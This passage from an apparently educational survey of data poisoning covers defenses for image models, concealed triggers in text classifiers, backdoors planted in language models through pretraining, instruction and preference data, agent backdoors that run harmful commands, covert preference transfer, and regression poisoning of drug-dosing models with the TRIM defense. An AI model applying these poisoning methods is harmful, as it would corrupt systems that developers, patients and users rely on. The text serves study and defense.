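Spectral signatures and activation clustering search a trained network's internal features for signs of poisoning, as they did in the tests on code generators. Neither method requires image data. When Abad and colleagues compared defenses in more than 3,000 experiments, spectral signatures often preserved accuracy on clean inputs but left the backdoor working.

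Activation clustering has had mixed results. In tests by Han and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor attack, from 91% to 4%, but only reduced that of another attack that selects the images to poison more carefully from 90% to 89%.

Many defenses do not work well on larger datasets. On ImageNet, only Meta-Sift, which selects images that are likely to be clean, reliably stopped the attacks while keeping the network useful. It held attack success to 1% or less, with accuracy between about 66% and 80%. But on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reduced accuracy to below 10% in the test against the Narcissus attack.

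Results also depend on the network's design. A defense called Trap and Replace lowered attack success on CIFAR-100 to about 7% on one convolutional network, but only to 51% on a vision transformer.

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect training and adds random noise. It can weaken the effect of poisoned examples without identifying them, and it also works on data other than images. Geiping and colleagues found that using it to reduce the success rate of the gradient matching attack below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points.

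### Defenses that use what photographs have in common

Photographs of different subjects share edges, textures and shapes, so a network trained on one collection can compute useful features for another. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* uses one such network, DINOv2, and a nearest-neighbor test like the one for spam filters to look for the wrong labels in the FLIP attack.

The test scored an AUC of 0.55 for dogs mislabeled as cats, little better than guessing, when the features came from a network trained on the poisoned labels. That network had learned to represent the mislabeled dogs like cats, so their labels seemed to match their neighbors'. With features from DINOv2, which was trained without those labels, the test scored 0.97.

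In the same paper, SPECTRE, a more robust relative of spectral signatures, reduced the attack's success to 1% when the attacker wanted trucks classified as deer, but it discarded 20% of the training images. A defense based on DINOv2 compared each image with the average features of every class. It discarded only 6% of the images and left the network more accurate and less vulnerable. On three pairs of more similar classes, the attack retained about a quarter of its success. An attacker who knew about this defense could also design label flips to evade it.

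Looking for wrong labels is less useful against clean-label attacks. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes a defense that removes images that fail a similar nearest-neighbor test. Han and colleagues found that this defense removed an average of only 39 of 500 poison images when tested against gradient matching.

SAGE, the defense that they propose, instead compares training images with a few that an expert has already identified as clean or poisoned. A network trained on CIFAR-100 supplies the features, and SAGE estimates the probability that image $i$ is poisoned as

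$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j \exp(\tau s_{ij})\, g_j}{\sum_j \exp(\tau s_{ij})}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the features of image $i$ and verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if the verified image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. A larger $\tau$ gives more weight to the most similar images. The defender removes any image that scores at least 0.5.

The default setup on CIFAR-10 uses 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned ones. Suppose $\tau$ is 10. An image with a similarity of 0.9 to each poisoned image and 0.5 to each clean one would score 0.85, so the defender would remove it. An image equally similar to all 22 would score 2/22, or 0.09.

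The table compares defenses against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, with 500 poison images and changes of at most 16. EPIC removes images whose gradients are unlike those of other images.

| Defense | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Images removed | Poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE | 5% | 90% | 897 | 480 |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 90% | 225 | 39 |
| Meta-Sift | 40% | 90% | 1,000 | 51 |
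| EPIC | 5% | 88% | 20,174 | 60 |

The removal counts are more informative than the attack success rates. Removing 225 of 50,000 images should not lower accuracy by 5 percentage points, so the defended networks were probably trained differently from the undefended one. That difference may also have weakened the attack, which would explain why Deep k-NN appears to work so well despite missing 92% of the poison. SAGE clearly found far more of the poison than the other defenses.

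The defense was less effective against backdoors. It reduced the success rate of the Narcissus backdoor from 91% to 13%, but another backdoor still worked 46% of the time. A rival defense, FLARE, stopped more of the attacks in most tests, but the resulting networks were only 46% to 55% accurate.

DINOv2 and SAGE's feature network both depend on similarities among photographs. Tables of network traffic or patient records are harder to defend this way, because their columns vary from one dataset to another. Random crops and flips also suit images better than programs, because a mirrored photograph of a frog still shows a frog, while a program with its bytes reversed would not run.

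SAGE also requires someone to find two examples of the poison first, which may be harder to do. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poison that left labels unchanged.

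## Text classifiers and language models

An attacker can hide poison in a photograph by changing every pixel slightly, but even the smallest edit to a text adds, deletes or replaces a character, which a careful reader can see. Text also reaches more models than most other training data. Many developers train language models on overlapping collections of web pages, and other companies build those models into chatbots, classifiers and coding tools, so one poisoned page can affect many products.

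### Triggers in text classifiers

Sentiment classifiers sort reviews into positive and negative, and toxicity classifiers flag abusive posts. An attacker who wants a toxicity classifier to accept abuse could add a rare word to some abusive training posts and label them harmless.

A rare word, like a rare feature value in malware, makes an effective trigger but also makes the poisoned examples easy to find. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that compares how often each word appears in the suspect data and in ordinary data. On a standard set of backdoored examples for language models, the filter flagged every example with the inserted word and no others.

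Some triggers are subtler than a rare word. Souly, Rando and colleagues list several in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, including a particular sentence structure, a writing style and punctuation marks. For instance, an attacker could rewrite every poisoned post to open with a clause beginning "when". Counting words would reveal little about the trigger, but people who write that way could activate the backdoor by accident.

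### Poison that never contains the trigger phrase

The trigger can also be a phrase that people already use. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made a sentiment classifier treat the title of a James Bond film as a sign of praise. The obvious method is to add negative sentences about the film to the training data and label them positive. A defender who noticed the classifier's errors could find those sentences by searching for the title, so the researchers looked for poisoned examples that had the same effect without containing the title.

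They started with sentences that contained the title and replaced one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until none of the title's tokens remained. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. With images, an attacker can nudge such numbers freely, but with text only the embeddings of real tokens are available. For position $i$ in the sentence, the method therefore looks for the token whose embedding $e'$ gives the lowest value of

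$$e'^{\top} \, \nabla_{e_i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's loss. It is small if a model that takes one training step on the poison then labels negative sentences about the film as positive.
- $\nabla_{e_i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the gradient, which gives the change in that loss as each number in the embedding at position $i$ increases.

Suppose embeddings have two numbers and the gradient is (2, −1). A token with the embedding (−1, 1) scores −3 and one with (1, 1) scores 1, so the first looks better for the attacker. The score is only an approximation because swapping a token is a large change, so the method tries the 50 best-scoring candidates and keeps the one that lowers the loss most.

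Researchers added 50 poison examples to a sentiment classifier's training set of 67,439. When the examples contained a film's title, the classifier labeled all 100 negative test sentences about that film as positive. When the examples omitted the title, it mislabeled 49 of the 100. Accuracy on other reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Models that generate text were harder to attack this way. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and tried to make it write negative sentences about the iPhone. With 150 poison examples that never mentioned the phone, the model did so nearly 20% of the time.

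The concealed poison often reads like nonsense, so a defender could look for text that a language model finds improbable. After checking the 622 most improbable examples in the sentiment data, about 9% of those under consideration, the defender would find only 18 of the 50 poison examples. Many real reviews also contain unusual sentences. Another method looks for training examples that the model represents similarly to the misclassified sentences. It found 42 of the 50, but the defender had to know the trigger phrase already and inspect 1,555 examples. Stopping training early also weakened the attack, but made the model somewhat less accurate.

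### Who supplies the data at each stage

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. In instruction tuning, developers fine-tune it on requests paired with good answers. In preference training, they use pairs of answers marked to show which one people preferred.

Anyone who publishes on the web might poison a language model's pretraining data. Later training stages use smaller datasets that developers can check more closely, so an attacker would usually need to work for a data supplier or publish a dataset that developers choose to use.

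### Pretraining with 250 poisoned documents

Earlier researchers had usually assumed that a pretraining attacker controls a fixed share of the data. This makes larger models look safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poison. A 0.1% share of 260 billion training tokens, for example, is 260 million tokens. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs more poison for a larger model.

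The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard training set had 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, though some of the smaller models trained on half or twice as much. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each training set. Each document began with an extract from a real text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor makes the model write gibberish after the trigger.

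They measured gibberish by its perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p$ is the probability that a language model assigns to token $t_i$ given the earlier tokens. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Random tokens are very improbable, so their perplexity is high. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

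The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. The table gives this total as a share of the standard training set.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
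| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The extra clean text did not protect the larger models, probably because it never contained the trigger and so did not change how they responded to it. The spam filter SpamBayes was similarly vulnerable to words that were new to it.

In another experiment, the researchers resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training batch made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor.

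Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviors, chosen partly because they can be measured during pretraining. The experiments do not show that 250 documents could teach a model more complicated behavior, that the result holds for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, or that the backdoor would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

### Getting a comment into the training data

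An attacker must also get the documents past the filters that developers apply to web text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that an attacker could do this through public comment sections. They inserted comments into saved copies of web pages and ran the pages through the tools used to build an open training dataset.

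About 3.4% of pages had comments. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get a comment into the training data 250 times. Advertisements didn't work because their text doesn't appear in the crawled pages.

Inserting 190,000 comments would not necessarily reproduce the 250-document attack. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain about 9,400 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in the pretraining experiments. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of false or biased claims.

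Developers could remove comments before training or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of the same page from different dates to find recently added comments.

### Instruction tuning and preference data

Fine-tuning can take even less poison. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, and fitted a formula to the success rate:

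$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.86 \, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the training set size and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a 70% success rate takes about 23 poisoned examples in a training set of 1,000 and about 27 in one of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit their data as well, but the raw results also show that the amount of clean data made little difference.

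One poisoned example can be enough if the attacker only wants to waste computing time. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to add a single poisoned example to GPT-4o's training data. The model then produced repetitive answers of up to 16,000 tokens, compared with 500 before. The attack cost less than a dollar.

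Models that learn from examples of worked reasoning are also vulnerable. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), poisoning 2% of these examples gave an attack success rate of more than 80%, while scores on standard tests stayed stable.

Preference training comes in two common forms. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the language model learns directly from the pairs of answers. In the older method, a separate reward model learns to score answers, and the language model then trains to get high scores. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models answer harmful requests when given a trigger, and compared poisoning one training stage with poisoning two.

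The instruction-tuning set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the backdoor work more than 90% of the time. Clean preference training then reduced the success rate to almost zero with either method.

When the attacker poisoned only the DPO data, the attack needed 2% of the preference pairs to reach 100% success on a small model. When 0.5% of the refusals (about 22 examples) were also poisoned, 1% of the pairs or less was enough for nearly the same success rate. With a reward model, poisoning 5% of the pairs did little alone, but it worked when the instruction data was also poisoned. This makes sense because a poisoned reward model can only reinforce harmful answers if the language model sometimes gives them.

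A developer who tests each dataset separately could therefore underestimate the risk. Looking for unusual preference pairs may not help either. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on backdoors, simple anomaly detection failed to stop poisoning of DPO data.

### What survives later training

The extensive training that follows pretraining might remove a backdoor before anyone uses the model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, using models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion pretraining tokens, then applied clean instruction tuning and DPO. They estimated that timed edits to Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of a similar dataset.

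Three of the four attacks persisted. The models still produced gibberish or revealed private text from their prompts when triggered, and they favored certain products or false facts without any trigger. The fourth attack, which was meant to make the models answer harmful requests, did not measurably persist. Safety training directly teaches a model to refuse such requests, but it includes no examples of how to respond to a trigger for gibberish.

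The gibberish attack persisted at poisoning rates as low as 0.001%, or about a million tokens. This is the same order of magnitude as the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, even though the two teams wrote their poison differently.

Souly and colleagues largely removed their language-switching backdoor by fine-tuning poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor. The test favored the defender, however, because the new examples opposed the exact behavior the attacker had planted.

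In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behavior, a backdoor meant to make an agent run a harmful command. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The table shows how often the final agent ran a harmful command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

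| Model size | Trigger is ordinary text in the user's request | Trigger is a rare string in material the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates count any success in 32 attempts, so they are higher than the chance of success on a single try. They are still strong evidence of persistence, because agents trained without poison never produced the command. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

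Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts of poison with the rare trigger. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of requests, again with 32 attempts at each. Those documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than was enough to make the gibberish backdoor reliable. Harder behaviors therefore seem to need more poison, although this was a single training run and the model went through much more clean training afterwards.

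A larger model can retain less of the poison than a smaller one. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a competitor that needed no trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the preference rose by about 19 percentage points after pretraining in both their smallest model (65 million parameters) and their largest (1.3 billion). After clean instruction tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

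In *Thought-Transfer*, further fine-tuning on clean data reduced the attack's success rate only from 81% to 80%. On a smaller model, two rounds of DPO reduced it from 60% to 51%, but the model's score on a mathematics test also fell, from 64% to 51%.

### Phantom Transfer

Most of these attacks leave something suspicious in the data, such as a strange string or a harmful answer. Draganov and colleagues created poison that looks harmless even to someone who knows how the attack works. They told one language model, the teacher, to admire a particular person, country or religion and to give brief answers to 52,000 everyday requests. They then deleted every answer that appeared to refer to the target, leaving answers such as temperature conversions and one-line definitions.

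Other models fine-tuned on these answers still adopted the teacher's preference. For example, when the teacher's preference was for Ronald Reagan, the new model often named Reagan as its favorite when asked a relevant question. The preference transferred even when the two models came from different companies. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models share associations between subtle choices of wording and the target, but they have not identified which features of the text transmit the preference.

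The paper reports that the attack survived 11 data-level defenses, although one was a control that deleted 10% of the examples at random. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target as its favorite after five of the 11.

| Defense | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Language model told about the attack and target | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
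| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Rewriting every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Classifier trained on examples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

No defense stopped all four versions, but two defenses worked better than the paper's summary suggests. Rewriting every answer cut the Reagan effect by more than two-thirds. The classifier eliminated the Stalin effect, but it was trained on examples of the poison, which real defenders would rarely have.

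The attacker also had an unusual advantage, because every example in these datasets came from the biased teacher. The experiment is a better model of a developer who downloads an entire poisoned dataset than of one who accidentally collects a few bad web pages.

Testing the finished model was more promising. When the researchers asked models direct questions, such as what their favorite thing was, a language model judge flagged something odd in every test on poisoned models and in 30% of tests on a clean model. The questions were much less effective against a version of the attack in which the preference appeared only after a trigger.

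### When the share matters more than the count

The finding that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough, regardless of dataset size, does not apply to every kind of poison. With Phantom Transfer, 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000, a 40% share in both cases. The attack changes a general preference, and ordinary answers may pull the model back toward its usual one.

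General damage also depends on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data without planting a backdoor and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$. It roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of poisoned tokens, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Simple theory predicts that $a$ is 2. A little poison moves the parameters a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near the lowest point of a smooth loss curve, the loss grows with the square of that distance. Doubling the poison would then quadruple the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues suggest that this happens because rare examples carry much of the useful information in text.

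Clean data can strengthen an attack. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model trained on the output of a misaligned teacher showed the unwanted behavior 70% of the time when its training data had 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples. With 150,000 of each, the rate was 26%. But when there were 500 poisoned examples, adding clean ones weakened the effect. Neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples is enough to predict the result of this kind of attack.

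### Tay and the Pravda network

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users led it to post racist and abusive messages. Wallace and colleagues cite Tay as a real case of unsophisticated data poisoning. However, users could also make Tay repeat offensive sentences by telling it to, which requires no training. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but it did not publish enough detail to show how much of the abuse Tay had learned and how much it had only repeated.

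The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time when asked about them. Many people took this as evidence that the network had poisoned the chatbots' training data.

But chatbots often search the web before they answer. A false article can then enter the prompt and influence the answer without changing the model's parameters. Several chatbots that NewsGuard tested linked to Pravda articles, which suggests they found them by searching. In a smaller study later that year, Alyukov and colleagues found that only 5% of chatbot answers repeated the disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. They attributed these cases mainly to a shortage of reliable sources on those questions.

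To separate the two causes, a researcher could ask the same model the same questions with web search turned off, then compare its answers with those of a model whose training data predates the false claims. The remedy depends on the cause, because a search provider can block a website immediately, but a false claim stored in the parameters remains until someone retrains the model. Zhang and colleagues' experiments show that poisoned pretraining data can change a chatbot's factual answers, so the network could in principle have this effect, but neither study of the network examined the chatbots' training data or showed that the effect had occurred.

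## Tables in healthcare and finance: dosing, diagnosis, credit and fraud

Hospitals and banks keep much of their data in tables. Each row describes a patient, a loan or a payment, and the columns mix numbers, such as age or income, with categories, such as genotype or state of residence. Models trained on these tables recommend drug doses, predict deaths, set interest rates and flag fraud. These models are usually linear regressions, ensembles of decision trees, or neural networks designed for tables.

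Medical tables are often small. A standard dataset on warfarin, a blood thinner, covers 5,700 patients, and one on diabetic eye disease has 1,151 rows. In a training set of 1,000 rows, an attacker needs 20 false ones to reach a poisoning rate of 2%. However, a stranger cannot add rows to a hospital's records by sending an email or uploading a file.

### Who can add or change a row

An insider with write access, such as a hospital clerk or a bank analyst, can change both the fields and the outcome of a record. Most experiments assume the attacker has this much power. In practice, access logs may record the changes, and a doctor who uses the same record for treatment may notice a false measurement.

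A partner institution controls every row it contributes to a shared dataset, including the labels. If ten hospitals contribute equally, one dishonest hospital controls 10% of the training data. Someone who publishes a dataset for others to use controls all of it.

Loan applicants have much less influence. They fill in some of the fields, but the lender may check them, and the label depends on whether the applicant repays. To control 1% of 50,000 loans, a group would have to obtain 500 loans and then repay or default on each one as planned. Payment fraud data is easier to poison because one criminal can make many transactions.

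There is little evidence on these attacks, and most of it comes from public benchmark tables. Documented attacks on models in use at hospitals or banks are hard to find. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) describes a gap in research and practice in applying image attack techniques to other domains.

### How one row tilts a regression line

Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of the fields, with weights that make the total squared error as small as possible.

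Suppose a clinic wants to predict the weekly dose of a drug from body weight. Five patients weigh 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 kg and need 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45 mg, so the fitted line gives a dose of exactly half the weight. The clinic's form accepts any dose from 0 to 60 mg. An attacker adds a sixth patient who weighs 90 kg and needs 0 mg. Both numbers are permitted, but the line becomes

$$\text{dose} = 33.75 - 0.0625 \times \text{weight}$$

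The model now recommends 31 mg for the lightest patient instead of 25 mg, and 28 mg for the heaviest instead of 45 mg. The effect depends on the patient weight in the false row as well as the size of the dose error. The same 0 mg dose at 70 kg, in the middle of the range, would lower every prediction by about 6 mg but leave the slope unchanged.

### Poisoning regression by gradient steps

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, carried out the first systematic study of poisoning linear regression. Their attacker wants to increase errors in general and solves the nested optimization problem as follows:

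1. Copy some training rows at random and move each outcome to the opposite end of its permitted range.
2. Train the model on the genuine and false rows together.
3. Calculate how a small change to one false row would change the trained weights, and how those weights would change the error on genuine data.
4. Move the false row in the direction that increases this error most, keeping every value within its range. Retrain and go on to the next false row.
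5. Repeat until the error stops rising.

For linear regression, the attacker can calculate the third step with an exact formula. The direction in which to move a false outcome $y_c$ has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{W}}{\partial y_c} \propto f(x_c, \theta) - f(x_c, \theta_0)$$

$\mathcal{W}$ is the error the attacker wants to increase, and $x_c$ holds the false row's other fields. $f(x_c, \theta)$ is the poisoned model's prediction for that row, and $f(x_c, \theta_0)$ is the clean model's. If the poison has already pulled the prediction down, the attacker lowers the row's outcome further. In the clinic example, the poisoned model predicts 28 mg and the clean model predicts 45 mg, so the attacker should lower the false dose, but it is already at the minimum.

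In earlier gradient attacks on classifiers, the attacker chose a label for each false example and kept it fixed. Regression outcomes are continuous, so the attacker can adjust them along with the other fields. On one dataset, the best version of the regression attack produced 6.8 times as much error as a version adapted from the attacks on classifiers.

The researchers tested the attack on 1,400 records from each of three datasets, using a third of the records for training. They scaled all outcomes to between 0 and 1. The results below are for LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights, at a poisoning rate of 20%.

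On house prices, the mean squared error reached 0.369. The square root is 0.61, so a typical prediction was off by 61% of the price range. On loans from the Lending Club platform, where the model predicts the interest rate, the mean squared error reached 0.038, for a typical error of 19% of the range. Jagielski and colleagues observe that a straight line fits the loan data poorly even without an attack. They suggest that poisoning does more damage when genuine rows lie close to a line, because false rows can then be much farther from it.

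The warfarin model predicts a patient's weekly dose from demographic information, genes and other medication. The table shows how far the attack moved its predictions. Ridge regression also penalizes large weights, but slightly differently.

| Share of patients | Minimum change in dose, ridge | Minimum change in dose, LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
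| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, so a 139% increase would raise it to 72 mg. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the dose still changed by 75% for half the patients.

Doctors would probably notice errors this large, because they monitor warfarin with blood tests and a model that more than doubles most doses would look broken. A 20% poisoning rate also requires adding about 100 false patients to a training set of fewer than 500 genuine ones, which a partner institution could do more plausibly than a clerk. A basic check might also catch the false patients. The model represents each category as a separate column, and the attack only keeps each column between 0 and 1, so it could create a patient with two versions of a gene that should have one.

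The attacker does not need complete knowledge, however. A simpler attack draws false rows from a distribution with the same averages and correlations as the training data, then pushes every value to one end of its range. The attacker needs only these statistics and some queries to the model. This attack takes a fraction of a second, whereas the gradient attack took several minutes on house prices. It was usually only somewhat less effective. The gradient attack also generally worked when the attacker designed the false rows using a substitute dataset.

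### Fitting the model to the rows with the smallest errors

Jagielski and colleagues propose a defense called TRIM. If the training set has $n$ genuine rows and $p$ false ones, TRIM looks for the $n$ rows that a single model can fit best:

$$\min_{\theta,\, I} \; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}^{I}, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |I| = n$$

Here $I$ is the set of rows to keep, and $\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}^{I}, \theta)$ is the training loss on those rows. Testing every possible set would take far too long, so TRIM starts with a random set of $n$ rows, fits the model to them, calculates the error on every row and keeps the $n$ rows with the smallest errors. It repeats the fitting and selection until the loss stops changing.

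In the clinic example, TRIM keeps five of the six rows. If it starts by leaving out the 50 kg patient, the line fitted to the other five rows predicts 26 mg at 90 kg. The false row has an error of 26 mg, larger than any other, so TRIM drops it and restores the 50 kg patient. The next fit recovers the correct line, and TRIM stops.

Five of the six possible starts lead to this result. But if TRIM starts by leaving out the genuine 90 kg patient, the fitted line predicts 18 mg at that weight. The genuine row then has an error of 27 mg and the false one only 18 mg, so TRIM keeps the false row and never corrects the mistake. To expose this failure, a defender can run TRIM from several random starts and choose the result with the smallest total error.

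With larger datasets, TRIM's mean squared error was within 1% of the clean model's in every ridge and LASSO test, and it took an average of 0.02 seconds. Other defenses did much worse. On house prices, the attack multiplied ridge regression's error by 60. RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets and looks for rows that don't fit, still left an error 4.7 times that of the clean model. Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight, more than tripled the undefended model's error. RONI, the defense proposed for spam filters, made the error 18% worse. It tests one example at a time, and a single false row among a hundred does little harm.

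TRIM also has a mathematical guarantee. Let $\alpha = p/n$ be the number of false rows per genuine row, $\hat{\theta}$ the best solution to TRIM's problem, and $\theta^{\star}$ the clean model. Then some set $\mathcal{D}'$ containing a share $1-\alpha$ of the genuine rows satisfies

$$\text{MSE}(\mathcal{D}', \hat{\theta}) \le \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right) \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{tr}, \theta^{\star})$$

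With one false row for every five genuine ones, the error on 80% of the genuine rows is at most 1.25 times the clean model's loss. However, TRIM may not find the best solution, and the guarantee does not cover the other 20% of genuine rows. In medicine, those rows could belong to patients with a rare genotype who need unusual doses. TRIM might discard them because the model fits them poorly, even without an attack.

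The defender must also specify for TRIM how many rows are false. If the number is too low, some poison stays in the data, and if it is too high, TRIM discards genuine patients' records. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tests warfarin dosing again at a lower poisoning rate of 2%. The attack still reduced the number of patients who received an acceptable dose, and a defense called iTrim undid much of the harm.

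### Diagnosis and random forests

Diagnosis is usually a classification task, where the model chooses between labels such as "diseased" and "healthy". *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues, 2015), an early study, tested attacks on six learning algorithms and five healthcare datasets. The attacks worked even when the attacker knew only summary statistics of the training data. In some cases they worked without any access to it, though less well. The proposed defense looks for unexpected changes in several measures of accuracy. It would probably miss a backdoor or an attack aimed at one patient.

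Random forests are popular for tables and have a reputation for resisting poisoning. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, using an attacker who makes random changes. Corrupting features in up to 35% of the rows had almost no effect on accuracy, whether the attacker set values to zero, replaced them with values typical of the other class, or moved them outside their valid range.

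This is partly because a decision tree tests whether a value lies above or below a threshold, so an absurdly high value counts the same as any other value above the threshold. In linear regression, the same value could tilt the whole line.

Flipping labels did much more harm. The researchers also tested a defense that splits the training data into separate parts, trains a forest on each, and takes a majority vote. The table shows accuracy on two datasets, one of musk and non-musk molecules and one of Android apps.

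| Dataset | Labels flipped | One forest | 3 forests | 21 forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 0% | 92% | 91% | 88% |
| Musk | 10% | 88% | 90% | 89% |
| Musk | 35% | 69% | 76% | 81% |
| Android malware | 0% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Android malware | 10% | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| Android malware | 35% | 76% | 84% | 96% |

Results on diabetic eye disease were similar, although the initial model was weaker, with a single forest only 70% accurate on clean data. With three forests, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, and flipping 35% lowered it by 10 points.

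Splitting the data seems to help because the forests learn from different wrong labels and therefore make different mistakes. If each of 21 forests were wrong 35% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong only 8% of the time. With three forests, it would be wrong 28% of the time. Anisetti and colleagues suggest instead that splitting helps because each forest gets less poison, but when an attacker flips labels at random, each part contains about the same share of wrong labels as the whole.

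Splitting the training data among forests loses some accuracy on clean data, because each forest has fewer rows to learn from. The loss could be serious for small medical tables. Splitting the 864 training rows for eye disease among 21 forests would leave each with only about 41.

### Missing measurements as a trigger

A trigger in a health record must look medically plausible. A height, for instance, cannot be negative and should not change from hour to hour. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by using a pattern of missing measurements as the trigger.

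They attacked models that predict whether an intensive care patient will die in hospital. The data came from MIMIC-III, a public set of records from a Boston hospital. Each patient's record covers 17 measurements, such as blood pressure, over the first 48 hours. Preprocessing turns it into a grid of 816 cells, with one row per hour. On average, 57% of the cells are empty because staff do not measure everything every hour. The software fills an empty cell with the previous value, or with a standard value if there is none. It also creates a mask, a second grid that marks which cells contain real measurements. Many models use the mask as an input because it improves their accuracy.

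The attacker chooses one mask, meaning a pattern of present and missing measurements, as the trigger. They edit some training records to match it by deleting measurements or filling empty cells, then reverse those records' labels. A random mask would look strange because real measurements follow routines, so Joe and colleagues trained a neural network on genuine masks and used it to generate a realistic one.

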